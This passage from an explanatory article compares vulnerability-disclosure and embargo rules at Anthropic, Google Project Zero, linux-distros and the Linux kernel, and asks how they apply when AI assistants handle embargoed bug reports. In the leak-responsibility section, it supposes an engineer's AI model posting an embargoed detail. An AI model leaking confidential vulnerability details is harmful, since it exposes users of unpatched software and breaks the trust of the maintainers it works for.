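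From January, Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, rather than 30, if a maintainer doesn't respond. It will wait 30 days after a patch, rather than 45, before publishing full technical details. The policy allows Anthropic to share some details as soon as the patch is out, so an assistant working under it would have to know which details are still private.

Google reveals that a flaw exists much sooner. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, would join Project Zero's trial of announcing within about a week that a flaw has been reported. Project Zero argues in its published answers that this "isn't materially useful information for an attacker", since all complex software has flaws. Chainguard's overnight search of PHP weakens that argument, although a search of a large product could still fail even when people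 know it has a flaw.

Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. At that rate, negotiating with vendors over extensions or whether a bug is fixed is becoming unmanageable. Fixed disclosure dates avoid much of this negotiation. They also make it easier for an assistant to determine when an embargo ends, provided nobody changes the date.

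Some participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing also had confidentiality agreements covering what the models found. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners initially asked for these agreements, and that Anthropic later changed them so that important information could reach more defenders.

Anthropic sets a stricter rule for people who report flaws in its own products through HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). They may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to "a third party" until Anthropic gives written permission. Taken literally, this rule would stop a researcher from using another company's AI service to write the report. A bounty programme could make this clear by listing the AI services that researchers may use.

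### Who is responsible for a leak?

The linux-distros rules make the member who shared the information responsible for dealing with a leak. If an engineer's assistant posts an embargoed detail, the engineer has to report the leak and investigate it. The rules make no exception for mistakes by software. This is sensible because the engineer chose what the assistant could read and where it could post. But if the leak happened inside the AI provider, the engineer can't finish the investigation alone.

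Some of these rules give a harmed project little basis for a legal claim. The kernel's security team can't sign confidentiality agreements because it isn't a formal body. OpenAI's disclosure policy "does not create a contract", and neither it nor Anthropic's policy covers reports that customers enter into ChatGPT or Claude. To hold its AI provider responsible, a project would have to rely mainly on its customer agreement.

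Organisations have enforced some embargo rules. Microsoft used a signed non-disclosure agreement to expel the partner it blamed for the 2012 leak. Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws by July 2025 and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had good reason to take its deadlines seriously. Anthropic has been less consistent in applying its 90-day deadline. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the deadline but remained unpublished, and Anthropic still had overdue reports in November.

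Rules about AI use are harder to enforce because a coordinator usually can't see what a maintainer types into a private account. Stanley described developers using public services for embargoed work and mentioned no penalty for any of them. The kernel's rule is also hard to enforce, since a reporter who wants an embargo can leave out that AI found the bug. The team may ignore AI-assisted reports that don't meet its standards, but that penalty is for poor reports, not leaks.
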